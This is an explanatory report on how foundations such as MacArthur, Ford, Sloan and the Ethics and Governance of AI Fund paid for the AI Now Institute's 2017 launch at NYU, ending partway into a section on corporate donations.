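# Foundation funding behind the AI Now Institute's 2017 launch at New York University

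## How AI Now came to open at New York University

The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of artificial intelligence in places such as courts, schools, hospitals and workplaces. Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, founded the institute, which opened at New York University (NYU) on 15 November 2017. Philanthropic foundations helped pay for the launch. The sources, amounts and terms of its funding matter more than they would for most university centers, because AI Now set out to study the industry that employed its founders.

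For sixteen months before the institute opened, "AI Now" was the name of a yearly symposium and the research project around it.

### The White House workshop of July 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI. They would cover legal questions in Seattle, AI for social good in Washington, safety and control in Pittsburgh and, on 7 July, near-term social and economic effects in New York (Inside Privacy, 2016). Darrow's (2016) Fortune article, *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, already listed Crawford and Whittaker among the scheduled speakers.

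The two of them co-chaired the New York event. According to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), the Information Law Institute, a law school center that studies information policy, held it with the White House at NYU's Skirball Center. The National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, was also a partner. By the AI Now Institute's own account, 100 experts received primers on the topics beforehand, spent the day in a closed workshop, and joined a free public program in the evening. The four themes were inequality, labor, healthcare and ethics. Crawford called these structural issues of the present, and asked who would benefit from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would bear the risks.

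Latanya Sweeney, who directed Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, criticized Google that day for an advertising program that offered arrest records to people who searched for names that sounded Black. She had asked Google to change it and, as GeekWire reported from the event, told the audience: "They chose not to do so." A Google employee was one of the co-chairs. So the founders' jobs did not keep their employers off the agenda, at least on this occasion, though this was only one panel and is not evidence about the effect of money.

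The New York symposium was the last event in the White House series. Four events had been announced in May, but Felten and Lyons (2016), writing for the science office that September, counted five, as did the National Science and Technology Council in its AI report the following month. The government's role in AI Now was to convene it, and at least some of the money came from elsewhere. The MacArthur Foundation, a large private foundation in Chicago, made a small award for the symposium.

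### From MIT to New York, July to November 2017

By the next summer, Washington had a new administration and the symposium had lost its government partner. It moved to the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for 10 July 2017. Wright (2017), in *AI Now Initiative Symposium on July 10th, 2017*, listed the evening's panels in advance: bias in AI systems, rights and liberties, and "Governance Gaps Under Trump".

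The format was the same, with a closed daytime workshop and a public evening event. Briana Vecchione (2017), then a Microsoft civic technology fellow, wrote about both in *AINow Symposium Recap*. Workshop participants gave short talks and then argued over how to define malpractice in AI, how to correct for historical injustice in data, and whose definition of bias to use. Vecchione already called AI Now a "soon-to-be NY-based research center". The AI Now Institute later thanked the MacArthur Foundation, the MIT Media Lab and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (the EGAI Fund) for supporting the event. Several donors had set up the EGAI Fund together that January.

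In their opening talk, printed in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), Crawford and Whittaker said that the policy process the Obama White House had begun was stalled and that the science office was no longer active on AI. They ended by announcing a new research institute in New York, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as its first partner.

They did not name NYU in that announcement, but the university's earlier involvement helps explain the choice. An NYU center had co-hosted the 2016 symposium, and the MacArthur Foundation's awards for both symposia went to NYU, including the award for the one held at MIT. The university was receiving money for AI Now more than a year before the institute existed.

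*AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), which the institute published in October, a month before its launch party, listed Whittaker under Google Open Research, NYU and AI Now, and Crawford under Microsoft Research, NYU and AI Now. The first of its ten recommendations, and the most quoted, was that public agencies in fields such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, meaning ones that outsiders cannot audit, test or review.

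### Posts and partners at the launch

The university's account of 15 November is *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, from NYU's engineering school, Tandon. Crawford and Whittaker had just joined the faculty of Tandon's Department of Technology, Culture and Society. Crawford was a distinguished research professor and a senior fellow at the Information Law Institute. Whittaker was a distinguished research scientist by May 2019, according to an NYU Law article on AI Now from that month.

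Crawford and Whittaker both kept their company jobs when they took their university ones. NYU Tandon described Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker as founder and lead of Google's Open Research group, and NYU Law described them the same way eighteen months later. These double posts are relevant to the later dispute over company money.

Six parts of NYU were partners: the Tandon School of Engineering, the Stern School of Business, the School of Law, the Steinhardt School of Culture, Education, and Human Development, the Center for Data Science, and the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. NYU Law named the same six in 2019, and a Courant website on AI at NYU lists AI Now as a related center. Whittaker said at the launch that the institute would have support across all six. NYU Tandon gave no figure for that support, so it is good evidence that AI Now was affiliated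 with NYU but not that the university gave it money.

The ACLU is the only well-documented launch partner outside NYU. Whittaker named it in November, as the founders had in July. The Miami Herald's *Need a job?* (2017) described the ACLU as forming the initiative with the researchers, but that was a short news item that relied on another outlet's reporting, and the founders only ever called the ACLU a partner. Whittaker also mentioned "other civil society groups" without naming them.

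It is unclear whether the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with research and advocacy groups, was a partner when AI Now launched. NYU Law listed it as a partner in 2019, and the Partnership on AI's undated page *AI Now Institute* confirms the membership, but neither source shows that the Partnership was involved in the launch.

AI Now's advisory board included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a California Supreme Court justice who spoke at the launch; Sherrilyn Ifill, head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organization; Nicole Wong, a deputy chief technology officer under Obama; and Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Harvard.

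### The gap the founders described

Crawford and Whittaker argued that AI was spreading through sensitive institutions faster than anyone was studying the results. In the press release for the October report (AI Now Institute, 2017), Crawford said that research into AI's real-world effects was urgently needed. Whittaker's complaint was narrower and, I think, stronger.

Whittaker said there were no agreed standards for checking where a system's data came from or how its algorithm would affect people once in use. The July talk had made the same point, that people would have to measure the effects of AI, using methods from several disciplines, before they could know them. Whittaker had worked on measurement before, as the founder of Measurement Lab, a project that collects open data on internet performance.

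The claim was much broader in the press. In *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, published in Quartz on launch day, Gershgorn (2017) wrote that there was almost no academic or corporate research on how AI affects society. That was wrong, or at least badly overstated. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes compared the article to a recent New York Times piece by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, which had drawn protests for a similar claim. Downes quoted the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan, who named nine universities, including MIT, Harvard and Princeton, with faculty and programs on the ethics of data and algorithms.

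AI Now's own publications support the objection. In July the founders had told their audience of a "big spike" in research on bias, and Campolo and colleagues called bias one of the most active areas of critical AI research that year. But few university centers were devoted entirely to such work. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018* (2018) later made the narrower claim that the institute was the first university research center focused specifically on AI's social significance. NYU Tandon's "first of its kind" is best read in that sense.

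### Four research areas

The institute announced four areas of work, and kept them through its 2018 report.

- **Rights and liberties** covered AI in policing, courts, immigration enforcement and public services. One of the founders' examples was a Texas ruling of May 2017 that teachers have a due process right to challenge algorithmic rankings of their performance.
- **Labor and automation** took in job losses, but also software that hires, monitors and manages workers. In July the founders pointed to Uber, which used its data to nudge drivers into longer hours.
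- **Bias and inclusion** concerned systems that learn prejudice from their data, such as language models that associate "woman" with "nurse", and the narrow range of people who build them.
- **Safety and critical infrastructure** was the thinnest of the four at the launch. It had no panel at the 2017 symposium and no chapter in the 2017 report. The nearest example in the October press release was a hospital system in Pittsburgh for sorting pneumonia patients, which missed a major risk factor for complications.

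The 2017 symposium and report had the same themes as this list, except that ethics and governance replaced safety and critical infrastructure. Knowing the difference can help when reading grant descriptions, because the MacArthur Foundation described its main 2017 award in terms of the institute's areas, not the symposium's.

### Why the money appears under "New York University"

When an institute inside a university is funded by a grant, the university is normally the legal recipient. *Award Management*, from the founders' school, NYU Tandon, states that funders award grants to the institution. The university's sponsored programs office reviews the terms, including reporting duties, publication rules and any restrictions. If the terms are acceptable, the office accepts the award and opens an internal account for the researchers who do the work.

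A funder's award record, its published entry for a grant, gives the recipient, amount, purpose and dates. For AI Now in these years, the recipient is NYU. The MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* lists the AI Now awards alongside grants for a workshop on migration research in Paris and a study of schools in Chicago. The Ford Foundation also names NYU as grantee and mentions AI Now only in the statement of purpose. The Hewlett Foundation's *New York University* records a 2017 grant for a different NYU center, the Institute for Policy Integrity, in the same way, so the practice is not a sign of secrecy. But searching only for a grantee called "AI Now Institute" can miss the money, and a foundation's total grants to NYU will include a great deal that did not go to AI Now.

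The MacArthur Foundation's $1.5 million award in 2017 was for *general support*, which meant that AI Now could spend it on any of its own work, but not on the rest of the university's. AI Now could therefore choose its own studies, within a program that the foundation had evidently read and liked.

A *project grant* pays for a stated purpose. In October 2017, the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for AI Now to create one post, a civil rights program associate. Such a grant gives the funder a more direct say in what the institute does, since the post might not exist without the money.

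The EGAI Fund was a *pooled fund*, in which several donors combine their money and give it out under one name. It began in January 2017 with $27 million, according to the Omidyar Network, one of its donors. The others were the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta. A grant from the fund does not show which donor's money the recipient received.

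The EGAI Fund also needed a *fiscal sponsor*, which the Gund Foundation's *The Role of Fiscal Sponsors* defines as a registered charity that oversees and administers money for a group or project working toward the charity's own mission. According to the New Venture Fund, when a foundation makes a grant to a sponsored project, the sponsor is legally the grantee and is responsible for the money. The Miami Foundation was the EGAI Fund's fiscal sponsor, as the Knight Foundation (2022) confirmed in an evaluation of the fund.

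Under these arrangements, Hewlett Foundation money could pass through the Miami Foundation and then NYU before reaching AI Now, so AI Now might not appear in Hewlett's own award record. NYU remained an intermediary until 2022, when AI Now began to operate independently. The institute is now a registered nonprofit that can take grants in its own name.

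## The MacArthur, Ford and other foundation grants in the funders' own records

The published award records of the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York funder of scientific research, list eight grants for AI Now's work at NYU, totaling $4,089,053. Nearly half of that came from a single Sloan grant in 2019, too late to affect the launch. Of the grants from 2017 or earlier, MacArthur's $1.5 million was by far the largest and the only one for general support.

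The funders date their grants differently. MacArthur gives the year and length of each award but no month. Ford gives every grant its own page, with the months of approval, start and end. Its two pages for AI Now are *For the AI Now Institute to establish a Civil Rights Program Associate* and *Core support for AI Now Institute's Policy Research Program*. Sloan gives only the year, though it mentions three years of work in its description.

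| Funder | Date of award | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | 2016 | $25,000 | 4 months | 2016 AI Now symposium |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2017 | $10,000 | 4 months | 2017 AI Now symposium at MIT |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2017 | $1,500,000 | 4 years 3 months | General support |
| Ford Foundation | October 2017 | $250,000 | January 2018 to August 2020 | A civil rights program associate |
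| MacArthur Foundation | 2018 | $15,000 | 1 month | Workshop on litigating algorithms |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2019 | $40,000 | 5 months | Two workshops on litigating algorithms |
| Ford Foundation | August 2019 | $250,000 | September 2019 to August 2021 | Core support for the Policy Research Program |
| Sloan Foundation | 2019 | $1,999,053 | 3 years | Research on the data behind AI systems |

The amounts are commitments. Foundations often pay a grant of several years in installments, and none of these records includes a payment schedule.

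### MacArthur's general support

MacArthur first gave a smaller amount toward at least one AI Now symposium, so it already knew the group when it committed the $1.5 million.

MacArthur's large grant averages about $353,000 a year over four years and three months. Ford's first grant, which paid for one position, averages about $94,000 a year, so MacArthur's would have covered nearly four such positions. AI Now could also spend the MacArthur money on costs that project grants often leave out, such as administration or a researcher's salary between projects. The grant was enough to keep a small institute open, but not to pay for everything AI Now went on to do.

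If the grant's term began in 2017, it ended between spring 2021 and spring 2022. The AI Now Institute says it became independent in mid-2022, so this one grant would have lasted for most of the institute's time at the university. MacArthur's NYU list includes no second general support award to AI Now.

The same year it funded AI Now, the MacArthur Foundation gave Cornell University $900,000 over three years and two months for an initiative on AI in the social interest. AI Now's grant was about a quarter larger per year. In 2020 the foundation gave Cornell another $750,000 for an initiative on AI, policy and practice.

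MacArthur gives only the year of the $1.5 million award, so it is unclear whether the foundation committed the money before the institute opened. Two details suggest that MacArthur did not make the award early in 2017. First, the foundation seems to list its NYU grants from newest to oldest even within a year, since a $1,000 supplement in 2024 appears above the $20,000 workshop grant it added to. The $1.5 million award appears above the $10,000 grant for the July symposium. That smaller grant lasted four months, so it probably began no earlier than March. Second, the description of the $1.5 million award refers to an institute at NYU, and the founders did not announce their plan for a New York institute until July. But someone could have written or revised the description later, and neither detail shows whether the award came before the launch.

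MacArthur's last two awards were for workshops on how lawyers can challenge automated decisions in court, in areas such as employment, social benefits and criminal justice. The first, of $15,000, supported a 2018 workshop that AI Now held jointly with NYU's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The second, of $40,000 in 2019, was for two more workshops, one in the United States and one in the European Union. MacArthur made both awards while its general support was still running, which suggests that it was willing to pay extra for particular events.

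### Ford's post and Ford's program

Ford approved its first grant a month before the launch, but the grant did not start until January 2018. It therefore could not have paid for the launch, or for the symposium and report earlier in 2017. With the grant approved, though, the founders opened the institute knowing they could fill one post.

The Ford Foundation wanted the associate to guide research on how AI affects the civil rights of people in general and of marginalized groups. At $94,000 a year for 32 months, the grant appears to cover one salary with benefits and little else. AI Now could presumably choose whom to hire and what that person studied within civil rights, but it could not move the money to another subject, such as research on hospitals.

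The second grant was for the same amount over a shorter time, or $125,000 a year. The Ford Foundation calls it "core support", which funders often use to mean general support, but this grant was limited to one program and to the study of AI's effects on rights and liberties. It still gave AI Now more freedom than the first grant had, since the institute could choose which people and projects within the program to fund. The two grants overlapped for a year from September 2019, when Ford's support averaged about $219,000 a year.

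Ford's funding was for civil rights work throughout this period, while MacArthur's main award covered all four of AI Now's research areas. This pattern later changed. The Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms of unaccountable and concentrated power* records a $367,500 general support grant to AI Now in November 2025. MacArthur's later $2 million was for work on national security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*.

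### Sloan's $2 million for research on datasets

Sloan's grant was about $409,000 larger than MacArthur's five awards combined. It came from a program for exploratory grants in technology and paid for research into the data that developers use to train AI systems and the benchmark datasets they use to compare those systems. The researchers would trace where some of the most influential datasets came from, how they had changed and who had used them. The Sloan Foundation expected visualizations, workshops, and papers for academic and general readers.

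Whether this was a grant to AI Now depends partly on the definition. Sloan names Jason Schultz, an NYU law professor, as the investigator and describes the grant as support for work by Schultz, Whittaker and Crawford. It mentions AI Now only as the institute that Whittaker and Crawford founded. But AI Now seems to have counted Sloan as one of its funders. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, lists the foundation among AI Now's past supporters, citing the June 2024 version of the institute's website.

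If the Sloan grant belongs in the total, most of the foundation money on record from the university years came with a stated purpose. General support made up about 37% of that money, or 43% with Ford's core support included. The AI Now Institute now describes its funding as generally not earmarked for specific projects. That description fits its largest grant in 2017, but not its largest grant in 2019.

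### The unconfirmed $1.5 million from Luminate

The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory of technology projects that serve the public, lists two grants to AI Now from Luminate, a philanthropic organization that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Each entry is for $1.5 million and is dated 1 January 2017. The directory cites no source for either.

The January 2017 date cannot be taken literally, because neither the institute nor Luminate as a separate organization existed then. Luminate says it was part of the Omidyar Network until 2018, so any grant in 2017 would have been the Omidyar Network's. A likely explanation is that whoever made the entries knew only the year and the database filled in the first of January. The directory may have copied an entry from Luminate's published grants, which list the year and amount, but this is a guess.

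No known record from Luminate or the Omidyar Network confirms the $1.5 million or shows whether the second entry is a duplicate.

There is some reason to take the first entry seriously, because the directory is right about at least one other Luminate grant. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund* (2021) lists $10 million from Luminate to the EGAI Fund, and *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) gives the same figure. InfluenceWatch includes both Luminate and the Omidyar Network among AI Now's funders as of June 2024, but it gives no amounts or starting dates and wrongly dates the institute's formation to 2007. Its profile is decent evidence that Luminate funded AI Now at some point, but very weak evidence about 2017.

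The second entry looks more like a data-entry mistake than a separate grant, because it has the same amount and date as the first. Two grants are still possible, since Luminate lists some grantees more than once, including the Partnership on AI.

The Omidyar Network also supported AI Now indirectly, through the EGAI Fund. Data & Society (2017), a research institute that also received money in the fund's first round in July 2017, named AI Now among the nine recipients. The directory's $1.5 million cannot be just this grant, because AI Now received only $662,000 from the fund.

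### Adding up the launch money

The documented launch funding totals $2,412,000, made up of $1.5 million from MacArthur (about 62%), Ford's first $250,000 and $662,000 from the EGAI Fund. The next table shows how the total and the shares would change if one or both Luminate entries were correct.

| | Documented grants only | With one Luminate grant | With two Luminate grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $2,412,000 | $3,912,000 | $5,412,000 |
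| MacArthur's share | 62% | 38% | 28% |
| EGAI Fund's share | 27% | 17% | 12% |
| Ford's share | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Luminate's share | none | 38% | 55% |

Shares may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

A single Luminate grant would leave MacArthur tied for first place, and two would put it well behind. MacArthur is therefore the largest documented funder of the launch, but it may not be the largest overall.

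The sum leaves out the $35,000 that MacArthur gave for the two symposia, which took place before the institute existed. Including it would raise MacArthur's share only to 63%. Timing matters more, because "launch funding" here means money that funders committed around the launch, and much of it paid for later work. Ford's grant began in 2018, MacArthur's lasted more than four years, and Etulain and colleagues give the EGAI Fund's total without dating the payments. If AI Now spent the MacArthur and Ford grants evenly, they would have provided about $447,000 in 2018, its first full year, a much smaller budget than $2.4 million might suggest.

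### Other support, and the funders' reasons

Foundations' award records do not cover what NYU contributed. They would not show who paid the founders' salaries at NYU Tandon, or whether the university charged the institute for its offices. NYU's accounts could show both, as well as what AI Now spent each year. The yearly figures above are only averages.

The $4.1 million from MacArthur, Ford and Sloan also excludes company gifts. InfluenceWatch lists Microsoft Research and the AI company DeepMind among AI Now's past funders, along with the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, the Minderoo Foundation and Pivotal Ventures, but gives no amounts or dates, so any of them might have given money in 2017 or only years later. The total is therefore a minimum for outside support during the university years, even before counting the EGAI Fund.

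The records also give the purpose of each grant, but not why the funder chose AI Now over other applicants, or whether there were any. MacArthur came closest to giving a reason. Sears wrote on the foundation's behalf in *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2017) that the problems AI posed for the public were unlikely to get enough attention without philanthropy. Sears's examples were bias against disadvantaged groups, systems that people could not understand or hold to account, and risks to civil rights, security and safety. Most of these match AI Now's research areas, although Sears did not mention labor or AI Now itself.

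In the same article, Sears reported that MacArthur was helping to form the Partnership on AI and had joined its first board as a representative of philanthropy. Companies held half the seats on that board. In the year it gave AI Now $1.5 million, MacArthur was therefore also working directly with the companies that AI Now had set out to study. This makes it hard to argue that the foundation was simply looking for a critic of the technology industry.

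## The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund's grant and what its evaluation found

The EGAI Fund gave AI Now $662,000, more than Ford's two grants combined. This is the only early funding whose results were later examined publicly. Etulain and colleagues at Caribou Digital, a research and advisory firm, evaluated the whole fund in 2022.

### The donors and the anchor institutions

When the Omidyar Network (2017) announced the fund on 10 January 2017, it listed how much each donor had promised. Etulain and colleagues later counted $1 million less.

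| Donor | Promised in January 2017 | Counted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | $10 million | $10 million |
| Omidyar Network (later Luminate) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Knight Foundation | $5 million | $5 million |
| Hewlett Foundation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Jim Pallotta | $1 million | not listed |
| Total | $27 million | $26 million |

The difference is Pallotta's $1 million. Either the money never arrived or the evaluators overlooked it. They counted $23,325,884 in awards and do not account for the remaining almost $2.7 million of the $26 million. Some of that presumably paid for running the fund, which had its own director.

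Hoffman, who was also on Microsoft's board, and the Omidyar Network together supplied 77% of the $26 million. If AI Now's grant drew on all the donors in proportion, about $255,000 came from each of those two, $127,000 from Knight and $25,000 from Hewlett. These shares are hypothetical, because the fund pooled the money. Hewlett's money may have come too late for the first grants, since the foundation's record of the award, *The Miami Foundation* (2017), is dated 7 August, four weeks after the fund announced its first recipients.

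The Miami Foundation, the fiscal sponsor, is a charity for Greater Miami that also administers money for other organizations. According to the Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, it had done this for Knight before and would administer the EGAI Fund day to day.

Under the January plan, the board awarding the fund's grants would include its three largest donors and its two "anchor institutions", the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The anchor institutions also received 62% of the money, with $8,314,773 going to Berkman Klein and $6,167,663 to the Media Lab.

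When the donors launched the fund, they mentioned AI Now's upcoming symposium at the Media Lab, and the Knight Foundation listed it among the activities the fund would support. So the fund's plans included AI Now six months before the founders of AI Now announced an institute.

AI Now probably did not have to compete for the grant. The fund had no plans for an open call in 2017, and Etulain and colleagues found that most recipients other than the anchors came through the networks of the anchors and the fund's director. The organizers wanted a "Silicon Valley mindset", meaning quick decisions without much formal process. They did not set up an 18-person steering committee to advise on selection until October 2017, three months after the fund announced AI Now's grant.

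### The July 2017 round

On 10 July, the day of the symposium, the fund announced its first $7.6 million in funding. The anchors received $5.9 million, and seven other organizations shared $1.7 million. In its copy of the announcement, the Omidyar Network described AI Now's task as empirical research on how AI was entering "existing critical infrastructures", particularly on bias, data collection and healthcare.

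This covers only part of AI Now's agenda, with no mention of labor or civil liberties. It also doesn't closely match the fund's priorities, which were media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. Healthcare was not among them, which suggests that AI Now had some say in what it would study.

The fund did not announce how much each of the seven would get. Etulain and colleagues give only the total each had received by the end:

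| Recipient | Total from the fund |
|---|---|
| AI Now | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute | $280,021 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | $252,291 |
| Access Now, a digital rights group | $200,000 |
| Data & Society | $200,000 |
| FAT ML, a conference on fairness in machine learning | $166,714 |
| Digital Asia Hub, Hong Kong | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,861,026 |

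AI Now received more than a third of this money, over three times the average of the other six. It was the fifth-largest recipient in the fund, after the two anchors, the news site The Markup, and Harvard's Shorenstein Center, but its share of all the awards was only about 3%.

The seven totals come to about $161,000 more than the $1.7 million announced, and the evaluators do not explain the difference. The fund may have added to some of the grants later, or it may have paid for the symposium separately, before the July round. The evaluators cite two final reports from AI Now, one from December 2017 on the symposium and one from March 2019, so there may well have been two grants.

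The dates of those reports also help in estimating the grant's annual value. If AI Now had spent all the money by March 2019, the fund provided roughly $300,000 to $400,000 a year, depending on when in 2017 the grant started. MacArthur's general support averaged about the same amount per year.

### What AI Now did with the money

The symposium is the best-documented result. AI Now reported 103 people at the closed workshop and 299 at the public event, which sold out with 390 more on the waiting list. Another 2,310 watched the livestream, and Google offices in the United States and Britain hosted three viewing parties. Many people wanted to attend, which is a fair test for a public event, but these figures don't measure whether the workshop changed anyone's research.

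AI Now also counted 63 pieces of media coverage. The Media Lab reported 115 for its Moral Machine, an online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the Oxford Internet Institute reported almost 50 for work that was still under way.

Under AI Now's grant, the evaluators list research on algorithmic impact assessments and on AI, gender and intersectionality (how forms of discrimination combine). The work on gender and intersectionality probably contributed to *Discriminating Systems*, AI Now's April 2019 study of the lack of diversity in the field. The evaluators also count the *AI Now 2017 Report* among the fund's products. They list no separate study of healthcare, although it was one of the three subjects in the announcement. Either the plan changed or the fund did not hold AI Now closely to it, so this project money may have been fairly flexible in practice.

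AI Now discussed impact assessments with Dutch officials and contributed to a briefing for the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of the US Congress. The evaluators cite both as examples of informing governments but do not claim that either changed a policy. The only example they give of a change linked to AI Now is in Canada.

### How an algorithmic impact assessment works

In an algorithmic impact assessment, a public agency reviews the likely effects of an automated decision system before using it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, proposed a process for this in April 2018.

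In Reisman and colleagues' version, the agency would review a system before acquiring it and then disclose it to the public. There would be a comment period, then a period for challenges on due process grounds, as in the Texas teachers' case. The agency would later renew the assessment, and it would also have to give notice of the systems it already used. Reisman and colleagues expected problems with deciding where one system ends and another begins, and with trade secrecy.

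Canada's version is a scored questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, a department answers 65 questions about risk, for up to 169 points, and 41 about how it is reducing that risk, for up to 77. If it scores at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, from little or no impact (up to 25%) to very high impact (above 75%).

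Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims has a risk score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum, which makes it level III, or high impact. With 62 mitigation points, the department can deduct 15%, which lowers the score to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and puts the system at level II. With 61 points, it gets no deduction and the system stays at level III. Higher levels have stricter requirements, for example on peer review and human involvement in decisions.

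The department completes the questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again before putting it into use, then publishes the final results. But the public has a much smaller role than in AI Now's proposal. Questions about consultation are worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score zero on them and still qualify for the deduction. People can contest decisions through whatever recourse the department provides, but the assessment itself has no comment period. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) describes the Canadian requirement as "checklist-style", which seems fair.

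### Did AI Now influence Canada?

AI Now reported that Canada's government, while drafting a standard on automated decisions, had proposed requiring an impact assessment for all systems. Etulain and colleagues repeat this in their chapter on policy changes.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an assessment and release the results before a system goes into production. Kaye (2024) confirms in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the directive took effect in April 2019, and lists the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the veterans' department among the agencies that have used the process.

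The final rule exempts national security systems and applies only to systems that departments developed or procured after 1 April 2020 (Government of Canada, 2021), so "all systems" overstates its scope. Within those limits the rule is broad, covering even software that only assists an official with an administrative decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

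It is much harder to show that AI Now had anything to do with it. Officials at the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for Canadian departments, were already working on something similar. According to the version history in the Government of Canada's draft white paper (2018), the drafters had removed a "risk test appendix" by 21 November 2017 because it belonged in a directive. That was six days after AI Now's launch at NYU and almost five months before Reisman and colleagues published their framework, so the officials cannot have taken the risk test from that framework.

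AI Now could still have influenced how the test developed. In the April 2018 draft, the officials planned a tool for deciding how much automation suited a program, with guidance linked to a risk score. Later that year, in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer advising the secretariat on AI, used the same name for it as AI Now did. Corriveau also wanted the results to be public so that researchers and civil society could compare systems. AI Now was asking for something close to this, and the timing is consistent with its having had an influence.

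But the idea could also have come from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who had written about such assessments in 2017. Corriveau does not mention AI Now, and the Government of Canada credits consultations with public institutions, academia and civil society without naming anyone. AI Now most likely contributed to a process that was already under way. There is no good evidence that Canada's adoption of the assessment depended on AI Now's grant.

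The evaluators may have had doubts themselves. In their summary, they place all the fund's public-sector changes in the United States, which leaves Canada out.

### How far to trust the evaluation

The Miami Foundation commissioned the evaluation in August 2021, more than two years after AI Now's final grant report. The foundation had administered the fund, so it had an interest in a good result. It also supplied the more than 200 documents that the evaluators reviewed, including grant agreements, financial papers and grantees' reports.

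The evaluators also criticized the fund for giving 80% of its money to academic institutions and only 15% of its places to grantees outside the United States. They found no lasting collaboration between the two anchors, although fostering it was one of the fund's main purposes.

A bigger problem is that most of the evidence came from people who had received the money. The evaluators interviewed 30 of the 37 people they approached, but 25 of the 30 were grantees and three more were from the anchors. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees and got eight replies. Nobody had written down at the start how the fund was supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct its goals from documents.

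The evidence for AI Now is even thinner. The evaluators cite no interview or survey reply from the institute, and their footnotes on its work mostly cite its own grant reports. Grantees have good reason to tell a funder about their successes, but little reason to add that a government had the idea first. The footnote for the Congressional Black Caucus briefing cites a report from Access Now, probably because someone confused the two names. For the Canadian claim, the evaluators cite only a government web page on responsible AI.

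The financial figures deserve more confidence because the evaluators had the grantees' financial documents, and the evaluators' totals for the anchors, the other invited grantees and a 2019 open competition add up exactly to the $23,325,884. The $662,000 is therefore probably right, even if its dates are unclear.

Etulain and colleagues acknowledge that they got most of their examples of grantees informing policy from the grantees themselves or inferred them, and that no one measured the effect. To test AI Now's claims of influence, they would have needed to ask the officials it advised, but they cite no interviews with officials in Canada, the Netherlands or the US Congress.

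## Company money, independence from the university and the changing research agenda

Microsoft Research and DeepMind gave AI Now money during its years at NYU, but no known public record shows how much. By mid-2022 AI Now was operating independently and no longer accepted corporate donations. Since then it has relied on foundations, and its research has moved from the effects of particular AI systems toward the power of the companies that build them.

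### What is known about the company money

InfluenceWatch took both names from AI Now's website. AI Now still alludes to such support when it promises that no funder, "past or present, corporate, foundation-based, or educational", dictates its research.

In December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, wrote in The Intercept article *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had partly funded AI Now. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so Ochigame may have counted one gift under both names, or Google may have given separately.

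The article also helps date the company money. At least some had arrived by the end of 2019, and AI Now had stopped accepting it by mid-2022. It is unknown whether any of it helped pay for the 2017 launch. The gifts could have been a few thousand dollars for a symposium or several hundred thousand a year.

Such gaps in disclosure were common at the time. Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, used freedom of information laws to show that Google had given Oxford University at least £17 million over five years, but the Oxford Internet Institute would not disclose the size of its individual Google grants. NYU is a private university, so a journalist could not use the same method there. DeepMind called its gifts to Oxford "unrestricted donations". If it gave to AI Now on similar terms, the money was general support, but neither DeepMind nor AI Now has published the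 terms.

The founders' salaries may have mattered more than the gifts. If Microsoft and Google were paying Crawford and Whittaker for some of the time they spent on AI Now, that pay was a subsidy no donor list would include. How the founders divided their time and pay is not publicly known.

### The case against company money

Ochigame had spent 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, and came to believe that technology companies were promoting "ethical AI" to avoid laws that would restrict their products. Ochigame argued that companies can accept voluntary principles and mild rules that require technical adjustments, but oppose bans. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a weaker law that would require tests for bias.

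AI Now is a minor example in this argument. Ochigame names it once, in a list of institutes that took industry money, most of them run by current or former technology executives. Ochigame refers to it only once more, in saying that Ito was in frequent contact with the people running all of these organizations. Ochigame cites no AI Now study that company money weakened.

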